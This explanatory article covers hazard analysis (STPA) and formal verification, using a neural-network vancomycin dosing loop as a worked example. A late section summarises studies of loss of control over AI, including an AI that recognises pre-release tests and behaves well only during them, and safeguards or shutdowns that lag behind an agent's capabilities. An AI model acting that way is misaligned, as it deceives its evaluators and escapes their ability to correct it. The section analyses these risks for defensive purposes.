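# Justifying the safety of AI systems: control-loop hazard analysis and formal verification

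## The safety claim and the control loop it concerns

Hazard analysis and formal verification are two ways of arguing that an engineered system is safe. In a hazard analysis, engineers work out in words how the system could cause harm, so that they can prevent it. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a model of the system never enters a forbidden state. Both practices are older than modern AI, but engineers now have to apply them to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on checking such networks, notes that engineers increasingly use them to control vehicles, robot arms and power systems.

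No one can say whether a network of this kind is safe without stating which harm they mean and what the network is connected to. Most of the subject's vocabulary exists to state those two things exactly.

### The parts of a control loop

A control loop, or closed loop, is an arrangement in which a controller acts on a process, observes the result and acts again. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the idea with a household thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, and the air in the room is the controlled process, which control engineers also call the plant. The heating is the actuator, which carries out the controller's commands. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to the controller as feedback. The controller also needs a process model, meaning its assumptions about the room, which feedback keeps up to date. If the sensor sticks at a low reading,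 the process model becomes inaccurate and the thermostat keeps heating a room that is already hot.

Designers build a control loop to work under certain operating conditions. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, gives the example in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

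A loss is an outcome unacceptable to those affected, such as a death, an injury or a polluted river. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant, where a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers control neither, so they aim to prevent the release. A safety property is a precise statement that the system never reaches certain states. Writing a hazard as a safety property makes it possible to prove or refute mathematically that the system avoids it.

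### A network that doses vancomycin

Hospitals widely use the antibiotic vancomycin to treat severe bacterial infections. Too much damages the kidneys, sometimes irreversibly, and too little leaves the infection untreated. The range between the two is narrow, and patients differ considerably in how fast they clear the drug. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway et al., 2026) cites a 31.7% rate of kidney damage from vancomycin among patients in clinical practice, and notes that doctors routinely miss the target range even when they monitor blood levels.

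Their proposed alternative is a neural network that sets the dose with no human in between. Every 12 hours it takes five inputs (the drug concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and outputs the size of the next dose. Temperature and white cell count indicate how ill the patient still is. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 artificial neurons. It was trained to imitate roughly 2,400 dosing decisions that a rule-based controller made for 50 simulated patients over 24 days each. Sirman and colleagues wanted a test case for verification, and the network is best thought of as one rather than as a medical product. They did not evaluate how well the trained network treats patients, in simulation or otherwise.

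The general terms apply to this loop as follows.

| Term | In the dosing loop |
|---|---|
| Controller | The neural network |
| Controlled process (plant) | The patient, whose drug concentration, temperature and white cell count change between doses |
| Sensors | On a ward, blood tests and a thermometer. The mathematical model has none: the network receives the exact concentration |
| Actuator | On a ward, a nurse or a pump. The model has none: the patient receives exactly the dose chosen |
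| Operating conditions | Patients aged 18 to 89, weighing 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, a white cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and a starting concentration no higher than the safe limit |
| Losses | Kidney injury; death or lasting harm from the infection |
| Hazards | A concentration above the safe limit; a concentration too low to work while the infection persists |
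| Safety property | The concentration never exceeds the safe limit at any time |

### Why safety belongs to the loop

Whether a dose is safe depends partly on how quickly the patient clears the drug. Suppose two patients get the same dose every 12 hours, and each dose immediately raises the concentration by one unit. The first patient clears half the drug in 6 hours, so a quarter of it is left when the next dose arrives. The second takes 24 hours to clear half, so about 71% is left. In the first patient, the peaks level off at 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 units. In the second, they run 1, 1.71, 2.21 and keep rising towards 3.41. If the safe limit is 2 units, the first patient stays below it, but the same doses put the second above it from the third dose on.

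A controller that uses feedback from the measured concentration can withhold the third dose. But the patient's safety then depends on the blood test being accurate and recent, and on the ward giving the dose the controller chose. The network in *Vancomycert* has no direct measurement of kidney function, which largely determines clearance, so it can detect a slow-clearing patient only indirectly, chiefly through the concentration. Examining the network alone, however thoroughly, would show which dose it chooses for each set of five inputs, but not what happens to the patient.

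Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts of a system interact. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson recounts in *Engineering a Safer World*, shows that a system can fail even when every part works as specified. The spacecraft's software was supposed to cut the descent engines at touchdown, on a signal from sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a landing, so the software cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so testing either one against its own specification would have found no fault.

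The mathematics of the subject puts the network in the same position. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on the verification of loops with neural controllers, defines such a loop by a list of eleven items, and the network is only one of them. Others are the permitted starting states, the equations by which the state changes, the permitted disturbances, the number of time steps, the goal states and the unsafe states. In simplified notation, the state at the next step is

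$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, u(x_t),\, w_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the present state, $u$ is the network, $w_t$ is a disturbance and $f$ describes the controlled process. An avoid property requires that $x_t$ stays out of the unsafe states at every step, for every permitted starting state and every permitted disturbance. A reach property requires that every such run arrives at the goal states. For the dosing loop, "no overdose" is an avoid property and "the infection clears" would be a reach property. Neither is a statement about $u$ alone. If $f$ changes, because the patient's kidneys work differently, an old result about the loop no longer applies, even though nobody has touched the network.

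### Where the two kinds of argument came from

*An STPA Primer* (2013) describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens". Most of the older methods date from the 1960s, when engineers built mainly with electromechanical parts and could find most design errors by testing. That left random breakage, so these methods trace chains of failures, such as the brakes failing, the car not stopping, and the car hitting the one ahead. Leveson came to think that such chains leave out too much and that investigators pick them too freely. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) gives the example of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after a pilot entered "R" instead of "ROZO" in the flight computer and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations of how one event led to the other, from the pilot's haste to the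 absence of a worldwide standard for navigation databases, and each fully accounts for the sequence. She replaces the chain with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that something in the design, operation or organisation did not keep the system within its safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a four-step hazard analysis method based on this model. It starts from losses and looks for the commands that could lead to them. STPA is about as old as STAMP, since Leveson (2003) had already compared it with fault tree analysis, one of the chain-based methods.

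Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every permitted input. It was first applied to computer programs. In the late 1960s the computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to attach logical conditions to points in a program and prove that they hold whenever the program reaches those points. Chip designers later used proof for circuits. Neural networks followed late, and they are hard to verify because their behaviour depends on thousands of trained numbers rather than on instructions a person can read. Reluplex was among the first tools to give complete answers about deep networks. Tools such as Marabou, which Sirman and colleagues use, turn the network's arithmetic into constraints and search for an input that breaks the property. If the search establishes that there is none, the property holds. Researchers have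 compared such tools in a competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) points out that most of these methods treat the network in isolation. Work on whole loops has gone on separately, largely among control engineers. A proof about a loop also needs a plant model, the set of equations that describe how the controlled process behaves.

Proof is attractive because it covers cases nobody has tested. Testing the dosing network at only 100 values of each of its five inputs would take ten billion trials. These would leave gaps between the values and cover only single doses, whereas a course of treatment is a long sequence of doses in which each depends on the ones before. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* accordingly treats testing alone as unable to provide guarantees for safety-critical loops.

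### Three questions for any safety argument

A safety argument uses premises to support a claim. It may consist of equations, a table of dangerous commands, or both within a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Evaluating it means checking whether the claim is the right one, whether it follows from the premises, and whether the premises are true of the real system.

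A safety claim can be true and still leave out an important harm. The dosing loop's safety property rules out a vancomycin concentration above the safe limit. A controller that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it, and the patient might die of the infection. Somebody also has to supply the limit, and the mathematics works the same way if they supply a bad one. Hazard analysis has the advantage here because it begins with people listing the losses they refuse to accept, and a doctor would almost certainly include untreated infection.

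Formal verification is much stronger than hazard analysis at showing that a safety claim follows from the argument for it. Sirman and colleagues used one program to check the network and another to check the reasoning that extends a single safe dose to any number of doses, so very little depends on a reader checking the algebra correctly. A hazard analysis usually concludes that the analysts have found the important ways for the system to cause harm. Their method can make the search orderly, but whether the search found what matters remains a judgement that no program can check.

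The dosing proof looks weakest in its premises. Its plant model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. Sirman and colleagues openly adopt this simplification to keep the proof tractable, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. The model also assumes that the patient swallows the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. Finally, the model assumes that each patient clears the drug at a fixed rate. Vancomycin can injure the kidneys, and injured kidneys clear the drug more slowly, so the treatment can change a rate that the proof treats as constant. Finding these problems requires patient data or someone who knows the patients, because rechecking the proof would not reveal them.

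## How STPA argues from losses to safety constraints

In an STPA, analysts agree on the outcomes they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, list the commands that could lead to those outcomes, and explain how each dangerous command could come about. Leveson and Thomas have them mark each entry with the earlier entries it depends on. A programmer who wonders why the dosing software must reject an old blood test can then follow these references back to the kidney injury that the rule is meant to prevent.

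The dosing-loop analysis below is an illustration, not a published study. It is set on an imaginary hospital ward, where a clinician, a nurse and a laboratory work with the network that Sirman and colleagues trained. A real analysis would be much longer and would need input from clinicians, nurses and laboratory staff.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

In the first step, analysts settle what they are trying to prevent. A loss need not be an injury, and a failed mission or a leak of data can count too. The analysts ask the people with a stake in the system what they value and turn each answer into a loss. On the ward, these include the two from section 1:

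- L-1: The patient suffers kidney injury.
- L-2: The patient dies or suffers lasting harm from the infection.

A public health official might add a loss that the illustration leaves out, which is that bacteria on the ward become resistant to vancomycin. Analysts may exclude a loss, but Leveson and Thomas want them to record the exclusion.

Next come the hazards, each with the loss it leads to:

- H-1: The patient's vancomycin concentration is above the safe limit (leads to L-1).
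- H-2: The patient's vancomycin concentration is too low to work while the infection persists (leads to L-2).

A wrong blood test is not on this list because it is a possible cause of a hazard, not a state of the whole system. Naming causes this early narrows the search, and analysts who start from a wrong blood test may never consider the nurse who gives a dose twice. "Vancomycin in the blood" is not a hazard either, even though every overdose involves it, because treatment is impossible without it. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about an aircraft being in flight. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because a phrase like "the patient is in an unsafe condition" doesn't specify the condition.

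Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, a condition that the system has to satisfy. Some constraints also cover what must happen if prevention fails:

- SC-1: The concentration must stay at or below the safe limit (prevents H-1).
- SC-2: The concentration must stay high enough to work until the infection has cleared (prevents H-2).
- SC-3: If the concentration goes above the safe limit, staff must find out within TBD hours and give no more of the drug until it has fallen (limits the harm from H-1).

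Here, "TBD" marks a number that a specialist in the drug still has to supply. Leveson and Thomas leave many such gaps in their examples. Engineers can use STPA to find out that they need a time limit, but not to work out what it should be.

Sirman and colleagues proved that their model satisfies SC-1, and SC-2 and SC-3 go beyond what they proved. Listing SC-1 and SC-2 together does not show that any controller could satisfy both. For example, a patient who clears half the drug every 6 hours loses three quarters of it between doses given 12 hours apart. If the safe limit is 2 units, the concentration just before each dose can be at most 0.5. If the drug needs 0.6 units to work, no dose given every 12 hours can satisfy both constraints. An STPA can therefore produce constraints that no design meets, and the analysts would need other methods to discover this.

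### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. Controllers with more authority are placed higher, so commands point down and feedback points up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is how it uses its process model to choose commands. A nurse's control algorithm includes her training and the ward's written procedures. The network has no written control algorithm or process model, so analysts have to reason from its inputs and outputs.

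On the ward, the patient receives vancomycin as an infusion, a slow drip into a vein.

| Part of the loop | Commands it gives | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Puts the dosing controller in charge of a patient, or takes over from it; orders kidney tests | Laboratory results; the nurse's chart of doses |
| Dosing controller (the network) | Tells the nurse the size of the next dose | Drug concentration, white cell count, temperature, age, weight |
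| Nurse | Starts and stops the infusion and sets its speed; takes blood samples | Dose orders; the patient's temperature and visible condition |
| Laboratory | None; it measures samples and reports the results | Blood samples; requests for tests |
| Patient (controlled process) | None | The drug |

In the diagram, the link from the controller to the nurse means only that the ward has some way of sending her a dose order. The order may reach her late, or she may doubt it and rightly refuse to follow it. Nobody can run the diagram as a simulation to see what happens. Leveson and Thomas normally leave sensors out until the fourth step, but the laboratory appears here from the start because so much depends on it.

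Drawing the control structure can expose flaws. For each controller, the analysts write down its responsibilities, the information it needs to fulfil them, and the feedback that would provide that information. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake system has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one.

The same exercise finds three gaps in the dosing controller's information. To keep the concentration below the limit, the controller needs the present concentration, but it receives a blood level without the time at which the nurse took the sample. To allow for a patient who clears the drug slowly, it needs a kidney test, or at least two blood levels with their times, but it has no input for a kidney test and does not store earlier levels. To avoid ordering a dose shortly after a late one, it needs the time the last dose was given, which the nurse writes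 on a chart that the network never receives.

The first and last gaps are harmless in Sirman and colleagues' model, with its exact readings and punctual doses, but not on a ward.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts go through the commands in the diagram and ask when each would lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a given context. This can happen in four ways: the controller withholds the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, such as an infusion, and not to an order for a single dose.

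| | Type | Unsafe control action | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Withheld | The controller orders no dose when the concentration is too low to work and the infection persists | H-2 |
| UCA-2 | Given | The controller orders a full dose when the latest blood level dates from before the previous dose | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Given | The nurse runs the infusion at high speed when the dose is large | None yet |
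| UCA-4 | Mistimed | The nurse gives a dose so late that the next one is nearly due | H-1, H-2 |
| UCA-5 | Stopped too soon | The nurse stops the infusion with half the dose still in the bag while the infection persists | H-2 |
| UCA-6 | Kept up too long | The clinician leaves the controller in charge after the patient's kidneys have begun to fail | H-1 |

An unsafe control action has to state its context, because ordering a dose is safe in some situations and unsafe in others. The context must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's beliefs about them. UCA-2 qualifies because the blood level measurement really is out of date. "The controller orders a dose when it wrongly believes the concentration is low" would not qualify, because the wrong belief is a cause of the error, and analysts look for causes in the fourth step.

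UCA-3 does not match any listed hazard. Vancomycin that enters the blood too quickly can cause flushing and a dangerous drop in blood pressure, even when its concentration is below the limit that protects the kidneys. When a UCA matches no hazard, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to suspect that the list of hazards is incomplete and revisit it. Here, analysts would add a loss (L-3, injury from a reaction to the infusion) and a hazard (H-3, the drug enters the blood faster than the patient can tolerate). Section 1's description of the loop did not include this hazard, and a model in which each dose acts at once cannot represent it.

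Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so analysts keep an unsafe control action (UCA) in the analysis even when a safeguard exists. A careful nurse might notice that a dose looks too large, but she might also be busy with another patient. STPA assigns no probabilities, so analysts record a weekly mishap and a once-a-decade one in the same way and can rank them only by the losses they lead to.

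Analysts turn each UCA into a constraint on one controller, just as they turn each hazard into a constraint on the system. UCA-2 becomes "The controller must not order a full dose when the latest blood level dates from before the previous dose." Leveson and Thomas call the list of four UCA types provably complete, but analysts can still miss a context in which a control action is unsafe.

### Loss scenarios

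A constraint of this kind specifies what the controller must do, but not what might prevent it from doing so. In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not reach the process as intended. A controller may give an unsafe command because it breaks down, follows a flawed algorithm, passes on a bad command from another controller, or has an inaccurate process model.

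Leveson and Thomas insist on whole scenarios because a list of single causes, such as "sensor failure", hides how causes combine. In one of their examples, an automatic brake system fails to brake after landing because it registers the aircraft as still in the air. The runway is wet, and the wheels slide over the water without turning fast enough to indicate a landing. This can happen even when the brake system and the wheel sensors are both working properly.

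For UCA-2, take the slow-clearing patient from section 1, who needs 24 hours to clear half the drug. Each dose adds one unit, and the safe limit is 2 units. Suppose, for simplicity, that the controller orders a dose only if the blood level plus one unit is at most 2. The level is 0.71 just before the second dose and 1.21 just before the third. Given the newer result, the controller would calculate 2.21 and withhold the third dose. But the laboratory has a backlog, so when the third dose falls due, the hospital's record system passes on the last result it has, which is 0.71. The controller cannot determine how old the result is, so it calculates 1.71 and orders the dose, and the patient's blood level rises to 2.21.

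The scenario leads to three requirements:

- R-1: The record system must send the sampling time with every blood level (UCA-2).
- R-2: The dosing software must not order a dose on a blood level that dates from before the previous dose (UCA-2).
- R-3: If no valid blood level is available when a dose falls due, the software must alert the clinician, who must decide on the dose within TBD hours (UCA-1, UCA-2).

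R-3 is needed because R-2 alone would exchange one hazard for the other. In the patient who clears half the drug in 6 hours, the concentration peaks at 1.33 units after each dose. If the software withholds the next dose because of a backlog, the concentration drops to about 0.08 within 24 hours of that peak, and the infection goes untreated. An engineer thinking only of the overdose could easily write R-2 and omit R-3.

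UCA-6 can come about through a person's false process model. The patient's kidneys begin to fail, a kidney test shows it, and the clinician reads the result. She leaves the controller in charge anyway, because she assumes that any system for dosing vancomycin takes kidney function into account. This one does not, and it can react only once the concentration has already gone up. Two more requirements follow:

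- R-4: The dosing screen must tell the clinician that the controller does not use kidney tests (UCA-6).
- R-5: If the latest kidney test is more than TBD hours old, or shows a decline of more than TBD, the controller must stop ordering doses and hand over to the clinician (UCA-6).

R-4 corrects the false belief, while R-5 still helps if the clinician ignores the screen. A designer might prefer to give the network a sixth input for kidney function. That could be better, but it would require training a new network and repeating the proof.

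### Searching the loop for scenarios

Working backwards from a UCA to its causes leaves a lot to the analyst's imagination. One of the handbook's two authors has since made this step more systematic. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes according to which part of the loop goes wrong. For each class, the analyst writes down what went into that part and what came out, and then asks how the one could have led to the other. For UCA-1, in which the patient needs a dose and gets none, the classes look like this:

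| Class | Part that goes wrong | Pattern for a missing dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The blood level correctly shows a low concentration, but the controller orders no dose |
| 2 | Feedback path | The concentration is low, but the blood level does not show it |
| 3 | Control path | The controller orders a dose, but the patient does not receive it |
| 4 | Controlled process | The patient receives the dose, but the concentration does not stay high enough |

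In the first two classes in the table, the controller gives the wrong command. An analyst who looked only for bad decisions by the network would miss the other two, in which the command is right but the hazard to the patient still occurs.

The analyst then explains how each pattern could arise. Class 1 could arise with an elderly patient, since older people with serious infections do not always run a fever. The network might treat a normal temperature as a sign of recovery and order nothing, even though the blood-level reading is accurate and low. Thomas lists conflicting inputs of this kind among the common causes. Class 2 could arise if the nurse takes the sample straight after a dose instead of just before the next one. For the patient with the 6-hour half-life, the laboratory would then correctly report 1.33 units, although only 0.33 would be left when the next dose was due.

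Thomas wants analysts to look for causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. In the second kind, every part does what its specification requires, as the leg sensors of the Mars Polar Lander did. The analyst may not know enough to find such causes. For example, an STPA specialist is unlikely to know when nurses actually take blood, so Thomas expects the team to ask someone who does.

Four classes for each of the four types of UCA make sixteen patterns. Analysts fill these in first, look for a fix at that level, and add detail only where they do not find one. On the ward, the class 3 pattern might need no further detail. The nurse could confirm each dose on the dosing screen, and the software could alert the clinician if no confirmation arrives within TBD minutes. This would catch a missing dose whether an emergency had called the nurse away, the order had gone to the wrong ward or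 the pharmacy had run out. It would also catch a missing dose whose cause nobody had thought of, which seems a real advantage over listing causes one by one.

The evidence that the newer procedure works better comes mostly from Thomas, its inventor. He lists more than a dozen projects since 2016, in aviation, nuclear power, cars and software, and reports that the procedure found previously overlooked scenarios in every one, but he gives no counts. He concedes that it takes longer to teach and is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. The sixteen patterns cover every part of the loop as the analysts have drawn it, but his lists of detailed causes within a class are not exhaustive.

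### The premises of the argument

Written out as an argument for the safety of the dosing loop, the analysis has five premises:

1. The losses are the right ones, and the hazards cover every system state that leads to them.
2. The control structure is accurate. It shows every controller, command and flow of information that matters on the real ward.
3. The analysts found every unsafe control action.
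4. The analysts found every loss scenario.
5. For every scenario there is a constraint that would stop it, and the hospital enforces that constraint.

If all five are true, the patient stays out of the hazards, because every scenario that could lead to a hazard is on the list and a constraint prevents it.

STPA gives the first premise some support. Analysts have to ask the stakeholders, and an unsafe control action that matches no listed hazard exposes a gap in the list, as the fast infusion did. But no entry in the table would have looked wrong if nobody on the team had known that a fast infusion is dangerous.

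Going through the responsibilities also gives the second premise some support, because it reveals missing feedback. Some mistakes in the diagram do little damage. If analysts label a command as feedback, Leveson and Thomas expect the same dangers to come up in the fourth step instead of the third. Leaving out a whole controller is more serious. Suppose a hospital pharmacist also adjusts vancomycin doses. One evening the network and the pharmacist each respond to the same high blood level by halving the next dose, and the patient gets a quarter of the original dose. If the pharmacist isn't in the diagram, the UCA table has no row for the pharmacist's actions. The checklist for the fourth step does mention conflicting commands from other controllers, which might remind analysts to consider the pharmacist.

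STPA helps most with the third and fourth premises. The analyst must check every command against the same four types of unsafe control action (UCA) and, under Thomas's procedure, every UCA against the same four classes of scenario. A reviewer can see which cells are empty and ask why. It is disputed how far this shows that the lists are complete, but it is certainly better than compiling them without set categories.

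The analysis provides no support for the fifth premise, because it gives the team a set of requirements but no evidence that the ward meets them. R-1 requires the record system to send the sampling time with every blood level, but the system may still drop it. The clinician may dismiss the alert that R-3 requires because she has seen forty others that day. Leveson and Thomas list test plans among the things that engineers can derive from an STPA, but someone still has to run the tests.

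Only the conclusion that the loop is safe depends on all five premises. The stale blood level is a real danger no matter how many others the analysts missed, and R-2 is worth having even if the diagram leaves out the pharmacist. An STPA is therefore much more dependable for finding problems than for showing that none remain.

### Control loops without equations

To begin an STPA, analysts need at least one controller, one command and one controlled process. They do not need equations for how the process behaves, so they can use the method where nobody could write such equations, for example where the process consists of a company's staff and the AI systems they work with. Since 2025, researchers have used STPA to study loss of control over general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and code.

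In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reverse the roles in the dosing loop. The controller is a human, such as an employee of the company that runs the AI, and the AI is part of the controlled process. They say that people have lost control when such a system no longer stays within its safety constraints, which is how STAMP describes any accident. They then list ways an AI could make each part of the loop fail.

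Many of their scenarios involve a person with a false process model. A developer may believe that tests before release have shown that an AI has the intended goals, when in fact the AI recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. People may also underestimate what an AI can do and guard it too lightly. Or they may overestimate it, much as the clinician does in UCA-6, and give it work it can't do. Other scenarios don't involve false beliefs. The people in charge may know they should switch a system off but leave it running because their business depends on it.

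Barrett and colleagues conclude that STPA can be a basis for classifying the routes to loss of control, and that their list can prompt analysts studying a particular system. They cite earlier work in which STPA revealed causes in an AI system that less structured methods may miss. They covered only one simple kind of control loop, and only while the system is in operation. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they regard it as an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people.

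*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two other hazard analysis methods to an AI company that uses an AI agent to write the company's software. The company is a generic one, pieced together from public documents. Its control structure has a safety and security team at the top, then the software engineers, then the agent, with the company's code as the controlled process. One of the losses is that people lose control of that code or the company's computer systems.

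They single out one of the eight hazards: "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model." Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always match the model's capabilities and level of autonomy. If the safeguards fall short, a second constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

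In one UCA that leads to this hazard, the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the team sees the problem in time, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, the warning sits in a queue. In the public documents that give a figure, a human reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. Testing the model would not reveal either scenario, because both arise from how the company works.

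Carlucci and colleagues were able to use the standard form of STPA on this system. They concluded that all three methods revealed risks that tests of the model alone would miss, and that AI companies should use such methods alongside those tests.

Their constraint is much harder to check than the ones for the ward, though. Laboratories can measure the concentration of a drug, but there is no agreed measure of a model's "actual capabilities", or of how well a set of safeguards matches them. Even if a company adopted the constraint word for word, an outsider would have no clear way to tell whether it was complying.

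Without a company's internal data, the authors could not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they declined to rank them. They note that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They had a language model suggest candidate loss scenarios for each UCA and a second instance sort these into groups. They advise readers to treat the results as candidates, not a complete list.

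## How complete a hazard analysis can be shown to be

A list of hazards supports a safety claim only if there is reason to think it omits nothing important. An analysis is complete relative to a model if it covers every possibility in the model, and complete about the world if it covers every possibility that matters in reality. A reviewer can check completeness relative to the model by going through the model, but this cannot establish completeness about the world, because the model does not show what the analysts left out of it.

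Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but their claim is about a model of the system. There is no fifth type because the four follow from how STPA defines a command. The proof doesn't show that the diagram is complete, so it doesn't help a team that has left out the hospital pharmacist.

### Context tables

In section 2, the contexts of the unsafe control actions came from thinking about life on the ward. A context table is a more mechanical way to find them. The analysts list the conditions that a controller needs to know about, which are the variables of its process model. They divide each variable into a few values and write down every combination. For the order of a full vancomycin dose, the variables might be:

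- the latest blood level: too low to work, in the working range, or above the safe limit (3 values)
- the age of that measurement: taken after the last dose fell due, or before (2 values)
- kidney function: stable or declining (2 values)
- the last dose: given on time, given late, or missed (3 values)

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 contexts. In each one the controller can order the dose or withhold it, so the full table has 72 rows. The analysts decide whether each row could lead to a hazard. Here are four of the contexts, with the two choices side by side. H-1 is a concentration above the safe limit, and H-2 is one too low to work while the infection persists.

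| Blood level | Measured | Kidneys | Last dose | Dose ordered | Dose withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | After last dose fell due | Stable | On time | No hazard | H-2 |
| Too low | Before last dose fell due | Stable | On time | H-1 | H-2 |
| Too low | Before last dose fell due | Stable | Missed | No hazard | H-2 |
| Above limit | After last dose fell due | Declining | On time | H-1 | No hazard |

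When the measurement is old and the patient has had a dose since, both of the controller's choices can lead to a hazard, so somebody else has to step in. In Section 2, requirement R-3, an alert to the clinician, came from a scenario involving a laboratory backlog. An analyst using the table would reach the same requirement even without thinking of a backlog.

If the patient missed the last dose, an old measurement is much less of a problem. The concentration can only have fallen since the measurement, so a dose is safe and the patient needs it. R-2 is ambiguous here because it forbids a dose when the blood level dates from before "the previous dose". A programmer who took that to mean the last dose scheduled, rather than the last one given, would withhold the next dose from a patient who had already missed one.

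The dosing network receives only one of the four variables, the blood level, so no amount of training would enable it to distinguish between the 12 contexts with a low level unless its other inputs differ. It should order a dose in some of these contexts and hand over to the clinician in others.

A program can generate the rows and check that the analysts have filled in every one, but this table is missing a variable. A low concentration is a hazard only while the infection persists, and none of the four variables records whether it does. Adding that variable, with two values, doubles the table to 72 contexts and 144 rows. All 72 original rows had reasonable-looking answers, because anyone filling them in would naturally picture a patient who was still ill. Nothing in the table revealed the omission, which is apparent here only because UCA-1 in section 2 mentions the infection.

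The choice of values can also hide unsafe cases. If a dose adds one unit and the safe limit is 2 units, dosing is safe at a level of 0.71 and unsafe at 1.21, yet an analyst might put both levels in the "working range". Splitting the range more finely would help, but ten more two-valued variables or splits would turn 36 contexts into 36,864. In practice, analysts have to decide what to leave out, and the table is complete only relative to those decisions.

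### Comparisons with older methods

Evidence that a hazard analysis covers the hazards that exist in the real world has to come from outside the analysis. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, describes three ways to get it. Researchers can compare an analysis with what later happens to the system, collect real accidents and check which causes each method would have found, or apply several methods to one system and compare the results. She remarks that few people had carefully evaluated any hazard analysis method, although engineers use these methods widely.

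The usual alternatives to STPA are fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of basic failures that would cause it. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, gives the example of two pumps that fill a tank. Either pump is enough on its own, and each can fail for four reasons, so 16 pairs of failures would stop the water. Simple algebra finds all 16 pairs, but it can't identify a fifth reason that the analysts left out of the tree. FMEA works in the other direction, with analysts asking how each component could fail and what would follow.

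Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many comparisons, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods did, and many more, in much less time. Their support for this is a footnote about talks at MIT's own STPA workshops.

In one published comparison, Leveson set her own STPA of TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend, against a fault tree drawn by the research organisation MITRE. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, and she considered it the best she had seen for a system with so much software. She found more unsafe commands with STPA and traced their causes further. The MITRE team had ended one branch at a pilot misled by the cockpit display, noting that this was a human-factors matter. Leveson went on to ask what information might be missing or wrong.

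Her most striking example is the 2002 collision over Lake Constance, in which a pilot received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an air traffic controller and followed the controller. Her analysis included that conflict, but MITRE's tree did not. She concedes that she knew about the accident beforehand and that hindsight may have influenced her. She also gives no counts in the comparison, and she invented one of the two methods, carried out the analysis and judged the result herself.

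Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, report a more formal test. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students had two hours of training in a method and two hours to apply it. The result was nine lists of safety requirements for software, three per method, with these averages:

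| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements found, as a share of the total for all methods | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Types of requirement found, as a share of all types | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced more requirements and took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The handbook's claim that STPA costs less therefore looks wrong, at least for beginners.

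The first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, is harder to interpret. If the STPA lists had contained everything on the other lists, STPA's recall would be 1. But the three averages add up to 1, which would happen if the total were the three lists added together, with a requirement counted again whenever a second group reported it. In that case the figures show only that the STPA groups wrote longer lists. The other explanation, that no two groups reported the same requirement, seems unlikely for something as simple as a train door. The study also had no true list of requirements to count against, and it counted a trivial requirement as much as a vital one. The researchers, whose group develops software for STPA, took their types of requirement partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

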